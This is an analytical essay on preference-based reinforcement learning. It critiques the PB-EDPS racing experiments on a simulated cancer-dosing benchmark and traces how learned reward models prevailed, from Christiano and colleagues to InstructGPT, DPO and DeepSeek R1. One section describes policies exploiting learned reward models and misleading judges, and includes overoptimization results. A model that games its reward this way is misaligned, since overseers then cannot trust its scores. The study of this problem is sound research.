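Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the race on several problems, but they tested the complete policy search only on cancer dosing. In the 2013 workshop paper, PB-EDPS had the lowest death rate of nine dosing methods after six months of treatment. In the 2014 article, methods that learned from preferences kept more patients alive than methods that learned from rewards, at least early in training. All of these results come from one simulator, and the survival rates in the two papers are inconsistent with each other and with the parameters in the article.

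### How the simulator works

In 2009, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, built the simulator to test whether reinforcement learning could discover treatment plans from trial data. It represents a generic, plausible cancer, not a specific one. Tumour size M and toxicity W start at random values between 0 and 2, and the monthly dose D changes them as follows:

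Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + 0.15·max(Wₜ, W₀) − 1.2·(Dₜ − 0.5)

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + 0.1·max(Mₜ, M₀) + 1.2·(Dₜ − 0.5)

In the simulation, a dose above 0.5 shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity, and a lower dose does the reverse. Tumour size and toxicity also make each other worse. Once the tumour reaches zero, it never returns.

The probability that the patient dies in month t is

1 − exp(−exp(c₀ + c₁Mₜ + c₂Wₜ)).

Fürnkranz and colleagues set c₀ to −4 and the other two constants to 1. If tumour size and toxicity add up to 2, the patient has a 13 per cent chance of dying that month. If they add up to 4, the chance is 63 per cent.

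With these constants, the risk of death depends only on the sum of tumour size and toxicity. As long as the tumour survives the month, the dose doesn't affect that month's sum, because a higher dose adds as much to toxicity as it removes from the tumour. A patient who starts with a tumour size and toxicity of 1 each has a sum of 2.25 after the first month on any dose. A high dose helps later, because the doctor can stop the drug once the tumour has gone. Three months at full dose followed by three months without the drug give this patient a 27 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 6 per cent at a constant dose of 0.5.

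Zhao and his co-authors found a similar pattern with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. One simulated patient received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, and then almost nothing. They trained the method on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 more. About 44 per cent survived six months, compared with 38 per cent under the best constant dose.

Their reward used scores of 15, 5, 0, −5 and −60, and they acknowledged they did not know how other numbers would change the treatment. The formula in the 2014 article differs slightly. It gives 5 points when tumour size or toxicity stays level, and scores either one 0 only if it rises by exactly one half.

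### Policies, settings and competing methods

Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the preference rule of Cheng and colleagues, which puts survival first and then compares survivors on peak toxicity and final tumour size.

Each policy had two parameters, the weights on tumour size and toxicity. Setting both to zero gives a constant dose of 0.5. Weights of 100 on tumour size and −2 on toxicity give the patient above nearly the full dose until the tumour has gone, and very little after that.

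They compared PB-EDPS with four kinds of competitor:

- **Fixed and random dosing.** Four policies always gave the same dose (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0), and a fifth picked one of these doses at random each month.
- **SARSA(λ).** This standard method learns from rewards how valuable each dose is in each state.
- **EDPS.** This is the same evolutionary search with a race on numerical returns.
- **Preference-based policy iteration.** This is the 2011 method of Cheng and colleagues, which learns to rank the doses in each state.

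SARSA and policy iteration could choose only among the four fixed doses, while the two evolutionary searches could choose any dose from 0 to 1. Differences in their results may therefore be due to the available doses as well as the learning method.

In both papers, the search kept the best three candidates in each generation. The initial step size was 2 in the workshop version and 10 in the 2014 version, although the workshop paper does not list 2 among the values tested. With parameters as large as these step sizes, most policies switch between almost the full dose and almost none.

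In both papers, the group repeated each method's training 100 times and tested every resulting policy on 300 virtual patients.

### The workshop results

The 2013 experiments allowed 5,000 training rollouts and added slight noise to the observed state. Busa-Fekete and colleagues reported these death rates:

| Method | Deaths in 6 months | Deaths in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| PB-EDPS | 20.9% | 71.1% |
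| Preference-based policy iteration | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| EDPS | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| Constant dose of 0.4 | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| SARSA(λ) | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Random dose | 35.5% | 78.5% |
| Constant dose of 0.7 | 38.3% | 76.6% |
| Constant dose of 0.1 | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Constant dose of 1.0 | 44.8% | 99.9% |

At six months, PB-EDPS clearly did best, with a death rate 7.4 percentage points lower than that of EDPS. SARSA did worse than a constant dose of 0.4. At 12 months, policy iteration did best, and PB-EDPS was only 1.3 points better than EDPS.

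Each rate covers 30,000 simulated patients, so chance in individual patients' outcomes has little effect on it. Differences between training runs are a larger source of uncertainty, and the paper doesn't report how much death rates varied between runs. If they typically varied by 10 percentage points, the 12-month difference between PB-EDPS and EDPS could easily be due to chance, but the six-month difference could not easily be.

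The authors also emphasised that PB-EDPS lies on the Pareto front, meaning that no other method had both a smaller average tumour at the end and a lower average peak toxicity. This is a weak test, because Fürnkranz and colleagues found in 2012 that all four constant doses were on the front, including the full dose, which killed nearly everyone in Zhao's simulation. The authors add that PB-EDPS stays on the front when the death rate counts as a third criterion. Barring exact ties, this is true of any policy already on the front, since a competitor would have to do at least as well on the third criterion as well as the first two to displace it.

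The 2012 article also reported a more demanding test, in which no random mixture of constant doses could match the learned policy on both tumour size and toxicity. Busa-Fekete and colleagues did not report this test for PB-EDPS.

### The 2014 results

The journal article doubled the budget to 10,000 rollouts and covered only six-month treatments. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tracked both reward and survival during training. In the first experiment, SARSA converged fastest and reached about the same final reward as other methods. Policy iteration earned less than the other learning methods. Both preference-based methods had higher survival than the reward-based methods during the first 4,000 rollouts, but the authors do not claim a lead after that.

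Survival was below 20 per cent for every method, and the authors suspected that so many deaths left the preference-based methods with little to learn from. They therefore ran a second experiment with c₀ = −8 and c₁ = c₂ = 1.5. These values lower the monthly risk of death from 13 to 0.7 per cent for a patient whose tumour size and toxicity add up to 2, and from 63 to 13 per cent for a patient with a total of 4.

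The preference-based methods now led to the highest survival and converged faster, but they achieved no more reward than constant or random dosing. PB-EDPS was again on the Pareto front, and policy iteration was close to it.

The authors took this as a sign that "the reward signal cannot truly express the real objective". The result shows that this particular reward is a poor guide to survival, but not that numerical rewards in general are. A reward of 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies has an expected value equal to the survival rate, so a reward-based method could have optimized survival directly.

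Busa-Fekete and colleagues did not run EDPS with such a reward. They changed both the objective and the race, so the higher survival may come from a rule that puts survival first rather than from learning through comparisons. SARSA and EDPS optimized a reward that also favoured small tumours and low toxicity.

The Pareto plots are also hard to interpret when most patients die. The averages cover all 300 patients, and a patient who dies is recorded in their last state until the end of the treatment. Someone who dies in the second month never reaches the toxicity of later months, so early deaths can make a policy look less toxic than it is.

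### Survival rates that do not fit together

The constant doses can be used to check the papers against each other because they involve no learning, so the training budget, tuning and noise in the observations cannot affect them. If the papers used the same simulated disease, a constant dose should lead to similar survival in each. Six-month survival in the 2009 and 2013 papers was as follows.

| Constant dose | Zhao and colleagues, 2009 | Workshop paper, 2013 |
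|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.4 | 37.7% | 68.2% |
| 0.7 | 27.5% | 61.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.3% | 55.2% |

In the first experiment of the 2014 article, constant dosing kept fewer than 20 per cent of patients alive. The workshop paper does not list its simulator parameters and refers to Cheng and colleagues for the set-up. The longer version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, by Fürnkranz and colleagues, sets c₀ to −4, as in the 2014 article's first experiment. With this value and Zhao's starting conditions, a constant dose of 0.5 keeps about 20 per cent of patients alive. That roughly agrees with the 2014 article but is far below the 62 to 68 per cent that the workshop paper reports for doses of 0.7 and 0.4. The workshop simulation must have used a much lower risk of death, started with healthier patients, or counted deaths differently.

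The article also swaps two of the growth rates, giving 0.1 for the effect of toxicity on the tumour and 0.15 for the effect of the tumour on toxicity, while Fürnkranz and colleagues give the reverse. Zhao's results support the 2012 version. At a constant dose of 0.5, his patients ended with an average tumour size of 2.13 and toxicity of 1.78, as the equations above predict. However, the swap does not explain the difference in survival. It leaves average survival at this dose unchanged because tumour size and toxicity start from the same distribution and count equally towards the risk of death.

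The results of the second experiment do not match its parameters either. The parameters imply that about 60 per cent of patients would survive on a constant dose of 0.5, but no method in the published graph exceeds 45 per cent. For the first experiment, a rough calculation over 16 starting conditions suggests that giving the full dose until the tumour has gone and then stopping would save about 37 per cent of patients, while every method stayed below 20 per cent. Either the program differed from its description, or all the learning methods missed much better policies, including some that PB-EDPS could represent. The results can therefore be used to rank the methods within each experiment, but they do not show that PB-EDPS found a good treatment.

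*Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (2023) uses the same type of model but changes the constants again, with c₀ = −4.5, a death penalty of −6 and a bonus of 1.5 for a cure. Survival rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the parameters match. According to a recent review, *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, using reinforcement learning for real patients requires reliable simulators, careful evaluation from existing data and clinical validation. The dosing experiments had no clinical validation and were presented as a benchmark for learning methods.

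### What the comparisons measured

The authors point out that with a death rate of p, both patients die in at least a fraction p² of comparisons. This is at least 64 per cent of comparisons at 80 per cent mortality, and at least 81 per cent at 90 per cent mortality. Comparisons in which both patients die do not show which policy is better.

Most of the other comparisons depend only on which patient survived. Suppose 20 per cent of patients survive under one policy and 15 per cent under another. Both patients die in 68 per cent of comparisons, exactly one survives in 29 per cent, and both survive in only 3 per cent. The difference in survival raises the first policy's win probability to 52.5 per cent. Tumour size and toxicity can change this probability by at most 1.5 points, so they cannot change which policy wins.

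In the first 2014 experiment, the preference rule therefore ranked policies almost exactly as a reward of 1 for survival would have done, except when their survival rates were very close. This helps explain why the preference-based methods did well on survival. It also means the experiment hardly tested the features that set preferences apart from rewards, such as survivors whose outcomes are incomparable, or policies that beat each other in a cycle. The second experiment tested these features better because it had more survivors, but the authors did not report how often either occurred.

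We also can't learn much about human judgement from the experiments, because a computer applied the preference rule the same way every time. A doctor comparing two treatments might get tired, change their mind or overlook a symptom. The rule also treated two deaths as incomparable, while a doctor might prefer one treatment if its patient lived five months longer.

### Which part of the method deserves the credit?

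PB-EDPS combines an evolutionary search, a preference rule and a race, and the experiments do not separate their effects. No experiment tested the same search with a fixed number of rollouts per policy, which would have shown whether the race helped. Under the published formulas, the 2014 races could hardly ever settle a contest, so their guarantee probably contributed nothing to the results.

The experiments also left out random search over θ. Their random baseline, which picks a random dose every month, is different and much weaker. With only two parameters, 10,000 rollouts are enough to try 100 random policies on 100 patients each. Without this comparison, it's unclear whether the task needed an evolution strategy.

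PB-EDPS ran with the settings that suited EDPS best, so its lead over EDPS does not come from more favourable tuning. But neither paper shows how PB-EDPS performs with settings chosen without a reward.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) provides some evidence of how hard the benchmark is. It used the same equations over 12 months, with every patient starting at a tumour size of 1.3 and no toxicity. A simulated expert preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration, found the best policy in its second iteration, and the paper calls the task "an easy problem" for that method.

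Their own method fitted a utility function to the expert's comparisons and caught up after 15 iterations of one comparison each. Its policies were neural networks with 397 parameters, while those in PB-EDPS had two. CMA-ES without a learned utility function remained far from the target after the same number of iterations. This version was easier than the one Busa-Fekete and colleagues used because the starting condition was fixed and the expert could rank every pair of treatments, so the number of comparisons is not directly comparable. Success on this simulator is only modest evidence that a method would work on harder tasks.

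## Why did learned reward models prevail?

A reward model trained on a judge's answers about some rollouts can score rollouts the judge has never seen. The preference-based race cannot do this, which is probably the main reason later work chose reward models. This is an inference, since the field's 2017 survey reports no experiment comparing the two, and several other differences between them could also explain the choice.

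### How a comparison becomes a score

A reward model is a function with adjustable parameters that assigns a number to each step of a rollout. The rollout's score R is the sum of these numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked the scores to a judge's answers with the formula

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where P(1 ≻ 2) is the probability that the judge prefers the first rollout. This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, and chess ratings work on a similar principle. Only the difference between the scores matters. Two rollouts with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 1, 2 or 3 points gives a win probability of 73, 88 or 95 per cent.

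Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the judge's answers most probable. The program does this by minimising the sum of −ln P(winner ≻ loser) over all comparisons. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to 1 − P(winner ≻ loser). An answer that the model considered 5 per cent likely therefore has 19 times the effect of one it considered 95 per cent likely.

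People sometimes press the wrong button, and under the plain formula one such mistake about two very different rollouts could badly distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent. They counted a tie as half a win for each side and left out pairs that the judge could not compare, whereas the race counts both cases as half a win for each side.

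Once the reward model fits the answers, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on the predicted rewards. In the 2017 system, the policy produced new behaviour while people compared short clips of it and the program refitted the reward model. In the Atari experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million used in training.

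### What carries over to a new generation

Wirth and colleagues point out in their 2017 survey that a method that ranks policies cannot reuse preferences for new pairs of policies, so it needs many preferences. In an invented example with two generations of dosing policies, all six patients survive.

| Generation | Treatment | Final tumour size | Peak toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 3 |
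| First | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 3 |

In the first generation, the judge prefers treatment 2 to treatment 1, and treatment 3 to treatment 2. These answers help determine where the evolution strategy draws its next policies. The race doesn't use the answers again, so it has to rank the policies behind treatments 4, 5 and 6 using only new comparisons.

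Suppose that a reward model gives each treatment the score −(a × tumour size + b × toxicity), where a and b are positive. The first answer implies that 2a + b is less than a + 3b, so a is less than 2b. The second implies that 2b is less than 2a + b, so b is less than 2a. Treatment 4 must then score higher than treatment 5, since a + 2b is less than 3a + b whenever b is less than 2a. The program can rank this new pair without asking the judge. Treatment 4 beats treatment 6 only if a is less than b, which is still unknown, so this would be a useful pair to show next.

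The saving depends on the assumed form of the score. A judge who accepts a toxicity of 2 only if the tumour disappears would give the same two answers in the first generation, but would then prefer treatment 5 to treatment 4. The reward model would rank this pair wrongly, whereas in the race the judge would be asked to compare the two treatments.

A reward model also separates learning what the judge likes from measuring how often each policy achieves it, whereas the race does both at once. Suppose 20 per cent of patients survive under one policy and 15 per cent under another, and the judge cannot rank the survivors. With the settings of the 2014 dosing experiments and a high enough cap, the race would need about 12,500 rollouts of each policy to tell the policies apart, and at least as many comparisons. A reward model could learn from a handful of comparisons that survival is better than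 death. The program would still need a great many rollouts to find out which policy saves more patients, but it could count the survivors without asking the judge.

### From ranked robots to language models

Learning a score from comparisons predates the racing method. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots. A reward for a single robot was hard to write because the goal concerned the whole swarm, and an expert could not demonstrate the right behaviour. But an expert could watch a robot and say whether it had done better than before.

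Their program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster. It scored runs with a weighted sum of these shares, fitted so that runs the expert ranked higher scored higher. An evolution strategy then used this score in place of the expert's rankings, with a bonus for behaviour unlike anything seen before. It tried seven variants of the policy at a time for several rounds and showed the expert only the best one.

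*APRIL*, the 2012 method that needed about 15 comparisons on a simpler version of the dosing problem, added a way to choose which policy to show the judge next. Many sets of weights fit the judge's answers so far. For each candidate policy, Akrour and colleagues divided these sets into those that rank its run above the previous best and those that rank it below. They estimated how good the winner would be in each case and picked the candidate with the highest expected result. On the mountain car problem, their method also needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that learns from an expert's demonstration. A fixed rule judged the runs in these experiments.

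A real person makes mistakes, above all when two runs are nearly equal. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, allowed for this by assuming that the judge is always right when the difference z between two scores exceeds some threshold, and increasingly unreliable below it. The threshold is unknown but lies between 0 and M. The probability of a correct answer is then

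½ + (z / 2M)·(1 + ln(M/z)).

This gives 92 per cent when z is half of M, and 67 per cent when z is a tenth of M. One wrong answer therefore cannot rule out the right score function. They report that the method solved its test problems, including a task on a real Nao robot, with a few interactions.

These three methods score whole runs. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann instead fitted a reward for single states, which let them use more of the data. After each new comparison, the program recalculated the rewards of every step it had recorded and used all of them to improve the policy. Each iteration used ten rollouts and one simulated preference (two preferences in the first). The experiments ran for 15 to 40 iterations, or 16 to 41 preferences.

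Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-built features with deep neural networks and hired contractors as judges. The contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 answers per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, 5,500 answers gave mixed results, and on Qbert the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

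The same design became famous through language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model to earn higher scores from it. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

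| Method | What the model scores | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | A whole run | 39 ranked runs in a maze |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A whole run | About 15 comparisons |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | A whole run | "A handful" |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | A single state | 16 to 41 comparisons |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | A single step | 700 (robots) or 5,500 (Atari) comparisons |
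| InstructGPT, 2022 | A complete response | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

The figures rise because the tasks became much harder, so the table is no guide to which method is the most efficient.

### A method that ranked policies and kept its data

A method can reuse old answers without a reward model. The Bayesian method that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published in 2012 learned about policies directly, and every answer still affected its estimate of every policy.

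The method assumes that a judge has an ideal policy in mind and prefers rollouts that resemble what this policy would do. If the ideal policy is π, the probability that the judge prefers rollout 1 to rollout 2 is

Φ((E[d(2, π)] − E[d(1, π)]) / (√2·σ)),

where E[d(1, π)] is the expected distance between rollout 1 and a rollout of π, σ is the judge's level of error, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. (Wirth and colleagues print the two distances in the opposite order, which would make the judge prefer the rollout that is further from the ideal.) The program multiplies these probabilities over all the answers so far to find out how plausible each policy is as the ideal. A policy that nobody has tried gets a plausibility from the old answers too.

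To choose a question, the program draws pairs of plausible policies and simulates their rollouts. It then picks either a pair of rollouts that differ greatly or the pair for which the answer should most change its estimate of how plausible each policy is.

This all depends on the distance d. Wilson and his co-authors used the straight-line distance between states, which the survey considers hard to use when states have many dimensions. In the dosing problem, for example, it would treat a change of 1 in tumour size as equal to a change of 1 in toxicity. Someone would also have to choose the distance between a dead patient and a living one, which brings back the kind of arbitrary number that preferences were supposed to avoid.

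Christiano and colleagues describe Wilson's method as learning a reward function, the distance to an unknown target policy, while the survey lists it among methods that learn a policy. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the important difference between methods is whether they assume some connection between one rollout and another. Wilson's method connects rollouts through distances and a reward model connects them through features, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues assumed no connection.

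### Did reuse decide the outcome?

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the 2011 robot experiments, which predate the race. Akrour and colleagues ran one version of their evolution strategy that used the learned score between demonstrations and another that asked the simulated expert about every policy. In a maze, the version with the learned score reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for the other. When two robots had to explore an area together, the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold.

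This is close to a controlled test, because the search was otherwise similar. But the version without a learned score differed from the Marburg race, which repeats its rollouts and bounds the chance of error. The learned score also saved the expert's time only by having the robot try more policies. If the program followed the published settings, it tried 70 policies between demonstrations in the maze, or roughly 2,600 by the time it succeeded. The version that asked the expert about every policy tried only 140.

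A further test showed that reuse does not always work. When the program fitted the score to the policy's 121 parameters instead of a description of the robot's behaviour, it learned very little and did not reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Small changes to a neural network's parameters can greatly alter what the robot does, so a policy's quality is hard to predict from that of policies with similar parameters. An evolution strategy that added a learned score for θ might have had the same trouble.

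Later authors often repeat the argument from reuse without testing it. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) list the Busa-Fekete method among those that optimise policy parameters directly. They write that utility-based methods may need fewer samples because they extract more information from each observation, but they cite Wirth for this and did not test the race. They also note that many methods of this kind assume that simulation between queries is easy. If a rollout takes as much effort as a judgement, as it might when a robot has to work with a person, using more rollouts to save judgements becomes much less attractive than it was in the maze.

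### Other advantages of a reward model

Short clips gave the 2017 system a second advantage. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing whole rollouts, as Akrour's group did, would take about ten times as much human time per comparison. A longer clip gave their system more information than a short one, but less per frame. Single frames worked much worse, partly because people need a moment to understand any scene, however short.

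A race could not easily use such clips because two clips usually begin in different situations, so the better one may come from the worse policy. A reward model avoids this problem because it only has to account for why the events in one clip are better than those in the other. Accordingly, the instructions told the contractors to ignore how the program had got into a situation and to judge only what they saw. The survey states that no algorithm known to its authors could handle preferences between rollouts with different starting states, but this seems to overlook the 2017 system, whose clips almost never started from the same state.

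Clips cannot fully explain why reward models prevailed, because reward models also prevailed where judges compared whole rollouts, as they would in a race. InstructGPT's contractors ranked complete responses, and its reward model gave each response a single score.

Compatibility with standard reinforcement learning probably mattered more. A reward model produces the signal that existing algorithms need, so improvements in those algorithms also benefit people who use reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained policies with two leading methods of the time and mostly kept the usual settings. An evolution strategy that receives only a ranking of whole policies has no information about which steps went well.

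Policy size was another obstacle. The race was part of a search over two parameters, and according to the survey, the usual limit for direct policy search is fewer than a hundred. Standard CMA-ES stores a covariance for every pair of parameters, or about 500 billion numbers for a network with a million parameters. This limit comes from the search method rather than the use of comparisons, so someone could have combined a race with a different search. Even then, each generation would have needed new judgements. A version of the dosing search that used fewer comparisons by matching rollouts one to one would still have needed about 30,000 for its two parameters, more than five times as many as the 2017 system used for an Atari game.

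The Busa-Fekete racing method may also have had little chance to compete. Christiano and colleagues cite the 2012 article by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and their co-authors and the preliminary 2013 survey, which discusses the racing method, but none of the papers on the method itself. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann do not cite those papers in their 2016 paper either, though they thank Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier for discussions. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues used real contractors as judges and showed results on familiar video games and a backflip, while the racing experiments used simulated patients and a fixed rule as the judge. Such a striking demonstration by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind may have influenced the field as much as any difference in efficiency.

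The evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct. Wirth and colleagues, who had developed several of the rival methods themselves, wrote in the survey that a satisfactory comparison of algorithms was not yet possible because each group changed the test problems to suit its own work. The 2016 paper comes closest to comparing families of methods. On the acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing up to a target height, the learned reward reached a median score of −211, compared with −385 for an earlier method that learned preferences between actions. That test did not include any method that ranks policies.

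A fair test would give a race and a reward model the same policies, judge and number of comparisons. On present evidence, reuse is the most convincing explanation because it follows from how the methods work and has some experimental support. How much it contributed is unknown.

### What a reward model gives up

Reward models can need a lot of data too. The survey notes that the deep network of 2017 scales much better than earlier models but requires many preferences, whereas typical methods solved the small standard problems with 5 to 40. In an earlier project, Wirth and Fürnkranz used annotated chess games to learn a scoring function for positions. Their best results took 2.12 million preferences, although the function had only 15 features. The survey concludes that utility-based methods are an important step towards practical algorithms, but that the number of preferences they require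 is still a serious obstacle.

A single score also forces all outcomes onto one scale. If A beats B with odds of 5 to 4 and B beats C with the same odds, the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C 61 per cent of the time. A judge with circular preferences would instead prefer C to A. If that preference also has odds of 5 to 4, the model fits the three results best by giving all three options the same score, which predicts even odds for every pair.

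Incomparable outcomes cause a similar difficulty. Wirth and colleagues point out that none of the utility-based methods can return a set of policies that represent different compromises. Of the methods they reviewed, only the Busa-Fekete method could deal with incomparable rollouts, and it treated them as equal. The 2017 system left such pairs out, but its model still scored and ranked them based on other comparisons.

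Scoring single steps also assumes that the value of a rollout is the sum of its steps' scores. The dosing rule violates this assumption because it depends on the worst toxicity during treatment. Suppose toxicity over three months is 3, 1 and 1 in one patient and 2, 2 and 2 in another. The second patient does better under the rule because their peak is lower, but the first has the lower total. A reward that penalises the cube of each month's toxicity would rank this pair correctly, with penalties totalling 29 and 24, and steeper penalties would come closer to the rule in general. The designer has to choose a model flexible enough to learn such a penalty. The race compares whole rollouts, so it doesn't have this problem.

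Reward models also do not solve the problem that made the cancer example famous, which is how heavily to count a death. Of the two invented policies described earlier, the first cures 51 per cent of patients and kills the rest, while under the second no patient is cured or dies. If a judge always prefers a cure to survival without one, and survival without a cure to death, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit those preferences. The first policy then averages 1.02 and beats the second, which averages 1. But scores of 2, 1 and −1 fit the same preferences equally well, and they reduce the first policy's average to 0.53, below the second's.

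Comparisons between single patients cannot decide between these scores because the judge never has to weigh a risk. The logistic formula does estimate the size of the gaps, but only from how often the judge's answers vary. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same comparison, the fit keeps improving as the gaps widen, so their final size depends on the limits the designer places on the model. Someone who trains a policy on the average score therefore trades deaths against cures at a rate that no one chose.

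### When the policy exploits the score

A learned reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in the comparisons it was fitted to. Training often moves the policy towards behaviour that the judge has never seen, and selects whatever scores highest there, including behaviour that the model mistakenly scores too highly.

Christiano and colleagues observed this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. In their main experiments, they collected new comparisons throughout training, but less often as it went on.

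Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller ones on its answers. As a language model was trained against one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. More data and larger reward models improved the results but did not remove the problem. InstructGPT's training limited it with a penalty that kept the language model close to its starting point.

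A policy can also win comparisons in a race by misleading the judge, but the race has no fitted score to exploit. If Busa-Fekete and colleagues had trained a model to stand in for the judge, as they suggested, policies could have exploited that model's scores.

Since 2022, two developments have reduced the role of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without one. Their method uses the language model itself to calculate a score for a response y,

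R(y) = β·ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives this response, π₀(y) is the probability under the original model, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. Putting this score into the logistic formula gives a loss that ordinary training can minimise directly. The reward model disappears as a separate network, but the assumption of a single scale remains.

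The other development replaces the judge with a program wherever a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with rewards for correct solutions to mathematics problems and for code that passes tests. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the model being trained can exploit them in long runs and retraining them takes a lot of computation. For helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple program can check, DeepSeek still used reward models fitted to preferences. Its 2025 article in *Nature* reports that it added these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because R1 began to exploit them when trained with them for longer.

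## Where did comparison of whole policies survive?

Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and their colleagues continued to study how to find the best of several options from pairwise comparisons, but as a problem in bandit theory rather than a step in policy search. In reinforcement learning, other researchers developed new ways to improve a policy by comparing its rollouts, though most of these methods again assumed a hidden reward. Researchers addressed circular preferences by looking for a randomised policy that no rival beats, and they now also use this approach to train language models.

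### What a dueling bandit assumes

Yue and Joachims were using the name "dueling bandit" in 2009, four years before the Marburg race, so this line of work began independently.

In their 2018 survey, Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain how regret measures poor choices by a learner that picks two of K options in each round. If the best option beats one of the chosen options 60 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, the regret for that round is the average of the two margins over one half, (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which gives it no information.

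Many algorithms therefore search first and then commit to the winner. If the search picks the wrong option with probability at most 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, committing to a wrong option adds at most 1 to the expected regret, because the regret per round is at most 1. A race could serve as the search phase, so the two problems are more closely related than the group's early papers implied.

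Yue and colleagues made three assumptions in 2012. Δᵢⱼ is again the win probability of i against j minus one half.

- **Total order.** The options have a true ranking, and the higher-ranked of any two wins more than half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity.** If i ranks above j and j above k, then Δᵢₖ is at least as large as both Δᵢⱼ and Δⱼₖ.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality.** In the same situation, Δᵢₖ is at most Δᵢⱼ + Δⱼₖ.

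If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent, these assumptions imply that A beats C between 70 and 80 per cent of the time, so the learner can infer a lot about a contest it has never tried. The algorithm of Yue and colleagues keeps one option as champion and compares it with all the others. It drops any option that clearly loses to the champion and replaces the champion with any option that clearly beats it. The expected regret grows in proportion to K·log T divided by the margin between the best option and its closest rival.

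A circle of policies violates the first assumption, but the second, strong transitivity, can fail even when there is no circle. The dosing rule P from earlier cures 51 per cent of patients and kills the rest, while under rules Q and R no patient is cured or dies. P beats each of them 51 per cent of the time, and Q beats R 99 per cent of the time. The order is P, Q, R, so strong transitivity would require P to beat R at least 99 per cent of the time.

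Yue and Joachims had relaxed this condition in 2011 by requiring only that γ·Δᵢₖ be at least as large as each of the other two margins, for some constant γ of at least 1. For these three rules, γ would have to be 49. Yue and Joachims's regret bound grows with γ⁷, here about 680 billion, so it would be too loose to be useful.

Later algorithms assumed only that one option beats all the others. Zoghi and colleagues showed in 2014 that regret then grows as K² + K·log T, where the K² term comes from trying every pair and does not increase with time. Komiyama and colleagues reduced the bound to the order of K·log T in 2015. These results still hold when preferences among the losing options form a cycle, but not when the top options do.

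### How the group bought fewer comparisons

If the result of one comparison gives no information about the others, a learner may have to examine all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of K options. Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues called this quadratic dependence on K "essentially unavoidable" in *Online Rank Elicitation for Plackett-Luce*. Between 2014 and 2015, the group tried two ways to avoid it, accepting small errors and assuming more about the options.

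The 2014 paper on ranking took the first route. Busa-Fekete and colleagues kept the Copeland score and made no assumption about transitivity, but they let the final ranking differ slightly from the true one. They measured the error by the number of pairs in the wrong order, or by how many places any option was out of position. The bound on comparisons still adds up a cost for most pairs, but the tolerance is meant to exempt the closest contests. (The printed sum instead leaves out the easiest ones, which contradicts the lemma it rests on.)

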